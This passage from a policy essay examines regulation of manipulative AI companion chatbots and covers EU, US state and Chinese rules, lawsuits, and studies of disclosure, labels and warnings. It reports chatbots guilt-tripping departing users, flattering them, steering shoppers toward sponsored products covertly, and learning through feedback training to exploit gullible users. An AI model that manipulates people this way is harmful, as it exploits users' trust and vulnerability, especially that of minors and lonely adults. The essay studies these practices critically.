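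Seven weeks after ChatGPT for Teens launched, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The group tested it extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. OpenAI announced further protections for teenagers at the end of October.

Character.AI took a blunter approach, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by November 25 and would be limited to two hours of it a day until then. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. This was almost purely a deployment choice, since the model didn't need to change.

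An age limit protects only the people it excludes, so it does nothing for adults who receive the kind of manipulative goodbye that De Freitas and colleagues found on Character.ai. A lonely 40-year-old may be easier to hurt than a sociable 16-year-old. Companies can check age much more easily than loneliness, and the public more readily accepts limits on children, which is probably why age has become the main dividing line.

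### Profit and restraint

All of this would mean limiting something that many companies sell. An app funded by advertising earns more when people stay longer, and its managers will know how much more. It seems naive to expect them to remove an effective tactic just because a researcher has called it manipulative.

The usual reply is that manipulation is bad for business because it makes users trust the company less. A rough calculation shows when this is true. Suppose people spend 30 minutes a day on an app and say goodbye once. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, "one more thing" kept people 82 seconds longer than a plain goodbye, and "I need you" kept them 26 seconds longer. If these effects lasted, the first tactic would add 4.6% to time on the app, and the second 1.4%. The first would increase total use unless it drove away people who accounted for more than about 4.4% of use, and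 the second unless it drove away people who accounted for more than about 1.4%.

Only the needy line put people off, so a company that wants to keep users' trust has a reason to drop the guilt trip but not the hook. The calculation probably exaggerates the gain from both lines, since users would learn to ignore a line they heard every night. But a company can replace a line that has stopped working and test the new one on thousands of users within a day.

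The way a company charges also matters. With a flat monthly fee, extra minutes of use bring in no revenue and add to the company's computing costs, so it has no direct reason to delay a goodbye. But it needs people to renew, and someone who would miss a companion badly is likely to keep paying. A subscription may remove the motive to delay goodbyes while leaving a motive to cultivate attachment slowly, which users are less likely to notice and resent.

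When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that it doesn't optimise for the time users spend there. Outsiders would find this hard to check, and a company can keep such a promise and still reward responses that users approve of, which may lengthen conversations anyway. The promise would be more credible if OpenAI published the measures it uses to decide whether to release a new version. It described some of them after the GPT-4o episode.

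Liability may be a stronger motive than trust, at least for preventing the worst harms. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI launched the teenage version while facing lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the launch, and OpenAI had been adding protections for teenagers for some time. But since families can sue over a death and nobody will sue over 82 seconds, lawsuits push companies to prevent rare tragedies but not the small, profitable kinds of manipulation.

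A company that gives those up on its own may also lose users to competitors that don't. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses a similar problem for the severe risks it tracks. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must first confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The framework no longer covers persuasion, so OpenAI could loosen its limits on manipulation to match a competitor without meeting any of those conditions.

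## What each view asks of governments

A law can make competing companies give up a profitable tactic at the same time, which no single company can do. Supporters of the deployment view want laws on products and practices, such as rules on what a companion app may say to a child. Supporters of the capability view want laws that apply to models before anyone has built a product on them.

American states have mostly chosen product rules. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes New York's 2026 legislative session as a shift from regulating AI developers to regulating uses of AI. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of rule.

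### Europe's ban on manipulative practices

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain practices. The first two bans, in paragraphs (1)(a) and (1)(b), concern manipulation. Both have applied since February 2, 2025, and a company that breaks either risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A regulator must establish all five elements of paragraph (a). The last column applies them to the companion that tells a departing user, "Please don't leave, I need you!"

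| Element | What the regulator must show | The companion's plea |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Someone sold, supplied or used the AI system | Met |
| Technique | It works below conscious awareness, or is "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" | Probably met |
| Distortion | It aims to distort behaviour materially, or does so, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful |
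| Decision | The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | Met for those who stay |
| Harm | Someone suffers significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Not met by one goodbye |

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 include systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data, or by gaming human feedback, without anyone intending it. The word "purposefully" therefore doesn't exempt a chatbot that learned to plead during training. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned to encourage bad habits in gullible users, fits the guidelines' description well.

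The harm requirement excludes far more. The Act's preamble mentions serious effects on physical health, psychological health and finances, and states that harm can accumulate over time. If a user encountered the same tactic once a day for a year, the extra seconds that De Freitas and colleagues measured would add up to 2.6 hours for the plea and 8.3 hours for the "one more thing" hook. Few regulators would call the loss of one working day a year significant harm. A companion that persuaded someone to drop their friends or spend their savings could qualify, but the regulator would have to show that the manipulation caused the harm.

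Paragraph (b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. Childhood clearly counts as a vulnerability, but according to the guidelines loneliness does not, because it can affect people in any social or economic situation. Paragraph (a) may still protect a lonely person.

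The EU bans manipulation by AI only when it also threatens serious harm. Without that limit, regulators would have to judge every pushy advertisement. But the limit leaves the small, frequent manipulation found in companion apps mostly legal.

### The American companion laws

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. More are likely, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

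All twelve laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten also protect minors, generally by requiring reasonable measures against sexual content, rewards designed to prolong use, and emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking an adult for help. The laws give adults much less protection, though Washington's is unusual in requiring companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age.

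California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, shows that an early companion law may do little about manipulation. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, when a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions.

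*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (California Legislature, 2025) attracted attention mainly because it lets individuals sue. Under section 22605, a person injured by a violation can recover the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. But the law doesn't prohibit chatbot messages that beg a user to stay, so users who receive them have no claim under this section.

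Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stronger law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026, as part of a package of laws (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It requires companies that operate companion chatbots to assess the risks to children every year and submit to independent audits. The audit reports stay confidential, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), so parents won't be able to use them to compare apps.

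### New York's twelve features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a much more specific law on October 28, 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has human emotions, imply that it has a relationship with the user, or make emotional appeals. It also may not flatter the user, ask unsolicited questions about feelings, or encourage secrecy. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

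The law also affects adults. A company may offer these features only to users it has determined to be adults, and it can't just take their word for it. New Yorkers will therefore get the restricted version until they prove their age. The company must offer more than one way to do this, including one that either doesn't need a government ID or keeps the user anonymous. It must delete the information after the check, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

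The legislators were specifically concerned about guilt. Markus Brinsa's commentary *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) cites the sponsor's memo, which describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users cast them aside, so that the users feel guilty and stay longer.

The law bans the least effective of the five tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested, but it may allow the most effective. A chatbot that tells a minor "Please don't leave, I need you!" clearly violates the law, because it claims an emotion and makes an emotional appeal. A character that grabs the user's arm probably violates it too, by suggesting that it is human or alive. But the most effective tactic, a line such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing", claims no emotion or relationship and contains no flattery. The law's only provision on engagement covers outputs that override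 the chatbot's safety guardrails, which this line doesn't obviously do. The attorney general can add features to the law's list, but only ones that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

The provision on memory, by contrast, covers too much. It bars chatbots from using personal or health information that a minor shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. Brinsa reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it, the chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn them. The evidence for such a strict rule is also thin. Kirk and colleagues found that memory had little effect over a month, although they studied adults, and children may respond differently.

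Banning flattery affects models as well as products. A company that rents its model from another developer usually can't retrain it, but is still liable for its flattery. The company can choose a different model, though, and the 14 that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested differed enormously in how often they agreed inappropriately. If enough companies avoided the worst models, their developers would have a commercial reason to improve them.

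### One bad reply in 100,000

The New York law applies if a feature produces a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum is unsure whether a single unexpected reply could make a company liable. The question matters because language models are unpredictable, and no developer can guarantee that one will never generate a pleading message.

Suppose a homework assistant has two million conversations a month with minors in each of several states, and it makes a guilt-inducing plea in one of every 100,000, or 20 a month per state. If New York's courts treated every plea as a separate violation, the company could owe up to $500,000 a month there. California's SB 1119 generally requires "reasonable measures", Brinsa explains, so the company could defend itself there by showing what it had done to prevent the pleas.

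Connecticut's law could be the strictest. Tobey and colleagues point out that it forbids companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Almost any chatbot can be made to guilt-trip a user if someone tries hard enough, so a literal reading would come close to banning companion chatbots for minors. Courts may read "reasonably foreseeable" more narrowly. California's legislature passed a similar test in *AB 1064* (2025), but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it might have kept minors from using such products at all.

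California's approach suits the technology best, since it requires companies to make bad replies rare. Its weakness is that "reasonable" is vague, so a company could keep adding safeguards that don't work. A regulator could fix this by setting a maximum rate of bad replies and measuring each app against it. De Freitas and colleagues needed only 200 goodbyes per app to tell the worst companion apps from the best, and a state could easily repeat their audit every few months.

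### Do companion laws cover general assistants?

Most people who look for companionship from AI use general assistants such as ChatGPT, so it matters whether these laws cover them. SB 243 leaves this unclear because it covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, which could describe almost any friendly chatbot. Before Newsom signed the bill, Crowell's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the definition might include virtual assistants on company websites.

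New York's new law is clearer. It covers any generative AI system with a language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts chatbots for customer service and for research or technical help, but only if they can't discuss anything else. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally. ChatGPT can discuss nearly anything, so the law almost certainly covers it.

Businesses object that this is too broad. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would have covered homework tools, coding assistants and language-learning apps, which don't pose the dangers of companion chatbots. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New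 York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Her organisation's example is a chatbot that praises a child for confiding in it. A court might see this as ordinary encouragement or as illegal flattery.

AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* explains that New York's 2025 law defines an AI companion by three features: it remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The state's 2026 law bans the unprompted questions for minors and severely limits the memory. A product that meets the 2025 definition can therefore hardly be legal for minors under the 2026 law.

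The businesses are right that the law could make useful tools worse, but excluding general assistants would be a mistake. A better law would keep the broad definition of a chatbot and shorten the list of forbidden behaviour, for instance to false claims to have feelings and attempts to stop a child from leaving a conversation. A coding assistant could obey those rules without becoming less useful.

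### Congress and China

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act in April 2026. According to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), it would let parents set time limits, change privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. The GUARD Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, according to Levy, so the state laws may face a challenge from the federal government as well as from the industry.

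China has addressed emotional dependence more directly. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a first draft of rules on human-like AI, covering services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft would bar providers from setting out to replace users' social relationships or make users dependent, and would require them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. When a user asked to leave an emotional companion, the provider would have to end the session promptly and could not obstruct them.

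Of these rules, the provision on leaving comes closest to banning manipulative goodbyes. It protects adults as well as children and doesn't require proof of serious harm. It would arguably also cover the "one more thing" hook, which New York's list may not include.

Other countries would find other parts of the draft harder to accept. It required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, which means analysing very private conversations. It also required them to keep chatbots from producing content the government considers a threat to national security. A democracy could adopt the rule on leaving without adopting these requirements.

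### Europe's rules for the largest models

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, but can argue that the model doesn't pose such risks. The Commission can also add models below that level to the group.

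Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

For each risk, signatories work out how the model could cause harm, evaluate the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They then compare the results with limits they set in advance. If the risk is too high, they must add safeguards or withhold the model. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and keep watching for problems after release. This is close to what supporters of the capability view want, although the developers choose their own limits, and OpenAI, for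 one, has set no tiers for manipulation.

The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It mentions conversations over many turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect, and both fit companion chatbots. Strategy and the targeting of large populations fit them less well, because there may be no one targeting a companion's users as a group.

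These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Compute is a rough guide to persuasive ability. A gain from post-training like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o would hardly affect whether a model crosses a threshold set in arithmetic operations. But a developer can calculate compute before training begins, while measuring persuasion requires a finished model and thousands of participants.

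### Two systems under the same rules

The table compares two hypothetical companies. One is a small company that downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, retrains it to be persuasive, and uses it in a companion app. The other is a large developer that sells access to a frontier model, which other companies build into their software. The frontier model has no persona or companion features of its own. In this example, both companies do business in Europe and in the American states concerned, and the laws due in 2027 are in force.

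| Rule | Companion app | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative practices | Applies if significant harm is likely | Applies to systems that customers build with it |
| EU duties on systemic risk | Don't apply | Apply, including tests for harmful manipulation |
| California's SB 243 and SB 1119 | Apply | Apply to customers who offer companions |
| New York's list of unsafe features | Applies for users not shown to be adults | Applies to customers who offer a covered chatbot |
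| Connecticut's test of what a chatbot is capable of | Applies for minors | Applies to customers who offer companions to minors |

A calculation shows how far the small model is from Europe's systemic-risk rules. If its original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the formula for compute gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

which is about one-fourteenth of the threshold. Retraining doesn't bring it much closer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations in this case. If the app's owner retrains the model once on 50,000 conversations of 3,000 tokens each, that takes

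6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁸) = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The owner would need about 33,000 times as much to reach the limit. Yet training on about this scale may be enough to matter, since Hackenburg and colleagues made their small Llama so persuasive using a reward model trained on about as many conversations.

So the app's owner could make the model much more persuasive, and no law would require a test of how persuasive it had become. SB 1119 comes closest to requiring one, but its risk assessment concerns children. Only the 2025 law's reminders and crisis procedures would protect an adult in New York who has proved their age. The EU's ban could apply only if someone noticed that the app was likely to cause significant harm.

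The gap is nearly the opposite for the frontier model. Its developer must test it for manipulation on a large scale, but may never learn that a customer has given it a needy persona and set it up to remember users' secrets. The product rules would then apply to the customer, who probably has less expertise and no access to the model's internals.

Lowering the compute threshold would be a poor remedy because a limit low enough to catch the small model would also cover many harmless ones, and their developers would have to pay for tests from which regulators would learn little. Governments could target the risk more efficiently by requiring testing when a company trains a model specifically to persuade people or make them attached to it, and then offers it to the public. A company could try to hide the purpose of the training, but investigators could look for evidence of it in the training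 data and rewards.

### What the courts can add

People who believe a chatbot has harmed them can already sue under existing laws. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the app's design had made him dependent on it.

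In May 2025 the judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. She could argue that the app's design was defective in the way a physical product can be, and the judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle her case and several others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had contributed to her son's death, and the free speech question remains open. Courts may face it again soon, because Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the vague language of New York's new law raises First Amendment concerns.

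Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and came between him and his family. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that Adam had misused the product and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The Raines' claims were still allegations when Brinsa wrote about the New York law in November 2026. SB 1119 is also known as Adam's Law. According to a press release from the California State Senate, Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT", but the Raines have to prove that in court.

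The number of lawsuits is growing quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. The states allege that the company violated consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three suits against OpenAI in San Francisco that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

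Lawsuits fit the deployment view quite well because plaintiffs complain about specific products and can demand internal documents that show what a company knew about its design. They are less useful against small companies, as Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests. The company filed in October 2026 and agreed to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million, according to Reuters' *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million and reports that the company blamed high development costs. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) also mentions legal problems.

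Disney's offer, the opening bid in an auction, would cover less than 40% of those debts. Bankruptcy also normally puts lawsuits on hold, and whoever buys the assets can often take them free of earlier claims. The threat of a large judgment therefore gives OpenAI, which could pay it, more reason to be careful than a small app that is already short of money. Governments could require companies that offer AI companions to carry insurance, which would give victims someone to collect from and insurers a reason to inspect the product.

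### A duty of care, or targeted safeguards?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls on Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies. They would have to take precautions in design, development and operation against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test their products for child safety and publish the results. A company that failed to do so would be easier to sue when a child came to harm.

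The group mainly argues that companies profit from engagement and can quietly abandon voluntary promises. It cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention." It adds that when large companies keep their promises, teenagers may move to apps with fewer safeguards. A federal duty would cover those apps too. The group also argues that OpenAI could probably have caught the failures that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens if the law had required an assessment first.

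Alex Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, accepts that children need better protection but thinks legislators are copying failed rules from social media. She opposes age checks for all users, bans on chatbots for minors and legal time limits. She wants Congress to require device makers to offer an optional "child flag" that parents could set once on a phone or tablet. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block children from that content. She also wants better parental controls and specific rules for conversations about suicide and for chatbots that offer professional services.

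Ambrose has a good case on age checks, since the flag would spare adults from having to prove their age or being mistaken for minors. Her warning against the "addiction" narrative also has some support, since De Freitas himself cautions against treating companion apps as inherently addictive. But her advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy" looks mistaken, because Cheng and colleagues measured harm to people's judgment after a single conversation, which a parental time limit would not prevent.

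The flag also works only if parents set it. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that teenagers often use companion apps without their parents' knowledge, and the parents of the loneliest teenagers may not check the settings. A duty of care makes the company responsible even when the parents do nothing.

A general duty of care is less clear to developers than a list of banned features, and a small company might not find out what "reasonable care" meant until a court decided. But New York's list already seems to miss the most effective tactic for keeping users who say goodbye, and companies can invent new tactics much faster than legislators can ban them. A general duty would cover new tactics as soon as their harm became foreseeable, including any that more capable models make possible. The best arrangement would probably combine a duty of care with public test results and a few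 clear rules, such as a ban on obstructing users who want to leave.

Both groups focus on children. Bereaved, isolated and recently divorced adults also use AI companions, and flags set by parents won't protect them. A rule against obstructing users who want to leave could protect these adults too, without anyone having to find out how old or lonely they are.

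## What each view asks of public education

Laws on companion apps take time to pass and still miss some products, so many people would like to teach users to protect themselves. The two views differ on how well such lessons would work. On the deployment view, manipulation comes mostly from a limited set of product tactics, and people can learn to spot a chatbot's guilt trip when they try to log off, much as they learned to spot email scams. On the capability view, manipulation comes mostly from models' growing skill at persuasion, so lessons based on today's chatbots will lose value as better models find approaches that nobody has taught, and users will need some other protection.

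Public debate often treats three different measures as one. Disclosure tells people that they are talking to an AI. Labels mark paid content or reveal what the system is trying to get people to do. Training teaches people to recognise manipulative tactics before they encounter them.

### Telling people that it is an AI

Companion laws require disclosure more often than any other measure, but it seems to be the least effective. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by almost 10 points out of 100, and the labels did not significantly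 change that effect.

Earlier results were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. Both findings can be true, because people may give an AI's argument a lower rating and still move towards its conclusion.

Disclosure also made little difference in conversation. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults chat with a political campaign's chatbot, just before the European Union's duty to disclose AI took effect that August. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent label and a banner. People learned almost nothing from the label, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI, just as Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was talking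 to a program.

In a stronger kind of disclosure, the chatbot itself says that it has no feelings. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed two short transcripts to 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and their parents. In both, a chatbot advised a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas. One chatbot said "I've got your back no matter what happens", while the other said that AI doesn't experience feelings and spoke in general terms. The children felt closer to the warm chatbot and trusted it more, but didn't find it significantly more helpful.

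This suggests that a reserved manner can limit attachment without making advice seem much less useful. But leaving aside children who wanted neither chatbot or were unsure, 67% preferred the warm one and only 14% the reserved one. Those who preferred the warm one had poorer family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the reserved one, so the children who most need the reminder may be the least likely to choose a chatbot that gives it. However, the children only read transcripts, and the chatbots differed in tone as well as in what they disclosed.

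### Labels on paid recommendations

Familiar advertising labels may work poorly when the advertisement is part of a conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick one about 20% of the time. The study's chatbots ran on five leading models.

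| What shoppers used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

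The detection score is the share of each shopper's guesses about promoted books that were right, averaged across all shoppers, with those who noticed no bias counted as zero. Only 22% of shoppers reported any steering when the chatbot promoted books without hiding it, and 15% did when it hid the promotion.

Sponsored choices were 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so labels may help a little, but most of the chatbot's influence remained.

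The way the chatbots persuaded may explain why. Choosing a sponsored book was most strongly associated with the chatbot raising doubts about the other books or describing them flatly, and a label on the sponsored book doesn't alert shoppers to that. Shoppers may also have seen little reason to resist, since a sponsored book can be a good one. When offered a dollar instead of their book, people kept the book about equally often in every condition. After the researchers explained the whole experiment, the share who kept it fell by about five points in all three persuasion conditions, including the one with labels, so the labels evidently left out something that mattered to people.

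A more informative label worked much better in the political experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the chatbot's actual instructions, including the policy it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. This halved the shift in opinion to 6.3 points. People in this group argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier and didn't leave sooner. Perhaps the disclosure worked because people already have opinions about policy, while a shopper comparing unfamiliar books has little information except the chatbot's descriptions.

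A companion app's company could disclose that it earns more when people stay and that it instructs its chatbot to discourage them from leaving. This might help users, but only if the company told the truth. If the chatbot learned during training to plead with users to stay, there would be no instruction to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that disclosures may become less effective as people get used to them, and a companion app's users would see one every day.

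### Warnings, lessons and practice

Even a general warning can reduce persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that developers can prompt chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut the change in political attitudes by 48%. That was only about two points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbots hadn't changed attitudes much to begin with. Adding which side the chatbot would take to the warning made no detectable difference.

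One of the experiments included a chatbot that used emotional appeals about housing policy, and there was no sign that the warning worked differently against it. But that result may not apply to a companion chatbot that pleads with its user, which is a very different kind of emotional appeal.

These results also bear on the prediction that lessons will lose value. Telling people about persuasion worked against GPT-4.1 and the much newer Grok 4.5 in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, and against a version of GPT-5.6 in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study. The topics and methods differed too much for a precise comparison, but so far there is no sign that better models have made warnings useless.

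Inoculation goes further than a warning by giving people weakened examples of manipulation to practise on. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which applies it to AI, describes a field experiment in which researchers showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about manipulation techniques, including emotional language.

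*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a more active lesson. In its 15-minute tutorial, people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and pick the replies that a reward model prefers. They also see how models use emotional appeals. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. The 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended a hotel.

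The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. For example, a chatbot that would otherwise persuade half of its users would persuade about 37% of them if they took the tutorial. The result was barely statistically significant. The tutorial also raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but this didn't explain their resistance, so it's unclear which part of the lesson helped.

The timing of help may also matter. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 Americans plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used five manipulative tactics at set points, including flattery and claims of human memories or sensations. People without help followed the steered advice 72% of the time. Those who read about the tactics beforehand followed it 60% of the time, and those who also wrote a manipulative message followed it 59% of the time.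 Neither difference was statistically significant. A cartoon dog that barked and showed a warning during the conversation significantly reduced the figure, to 54%. Making people reply to each warning seemed to weaken the effect, with 63% of the steered advice followed.

The experiment had only 30 people in each group, so it can't show that live warnings work better than lessons. The lessons may well have worked too, but the study was too small to confirm it.

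### Why knowing may not protect people

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also let participants flag any message that seemed manipulative, and 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. The barking dog changed what people did without making them flag more messages. People flagged claims of human experience more often than any other tactic, but still followed the advice that came with those claims 73% of the time.

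In De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment, too, three-quarters of the people who kept writing still said they wanted to leave. More than half of those who received the neediest reply answered it politely. One participant answered "You have been more than enough" when the chatbot kept pleading and asked whether it mattered to them at all.

Lessons about AI mostly correct false beliefs, but people don't need a false belief to be polite to a chatbot. Someone can know that it feels nothing and still find it unpleasant to ignore its plea. A useful lesson might have people practise closing an app without replying, the way they practise hanging up on a telephone scammer, but none of these trials taught that.

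Education also depends on people being able to spot manipulation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) offers some encouragement. In the study, 3,160 people used a chatbot for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, some of the chatbots quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single open conversation. In the book experiment, too, people made a third fewer sponsored choices when the chatbot hid its intent.

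The encouragement is limited, because hidden political persuasion failed mainly when it had few opportunities. People rarely talk to a chatbot about basic income, but they often talk to a companion about their feelings. Even the AI bookseller that hid its influence nearly doubled the rate of sponsored choices compared with a search page. If future models can hide their influence without weakening it, the capability view will be right that lessons in spotting tactics are useful only for a limited time.

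### Could warnings make people distrust good advice?

A person who learns to suspect every chatbot may ignore one that correctly tells them to see a doctor. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI after their warning. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, since people can say they trust AI as much as before and still reject a particular piece of good advice.

Fan and colleagues tested advice more directly, and their results are less encouraging. People who had taken the tutorial were persuaded less in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal and the hotel recommendation, so it seems to have built resistance to persuasion in general. They also showed some signs of discernment. They rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, and those who gave money gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot without a cause. But the groups were small, and participants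 knew that nobody would really take their money.

Honest campaigns could also suffer from the more informative labels. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the chatbot's instructions thought less of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against it. In this case the reaction seems fair, since the instructions included hiding the goal. A health service that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might face some of the same reaction without deserving it.

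### A second AI on the user's side

If people can't watch for manipulation all the time, another AI could do it for them. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second language model that reads the conversation after each chatbot message. It either does nothing or sends the user a private note, usually with a reason and a suggestion. It can't block or change anything, so the user still makes the decision.

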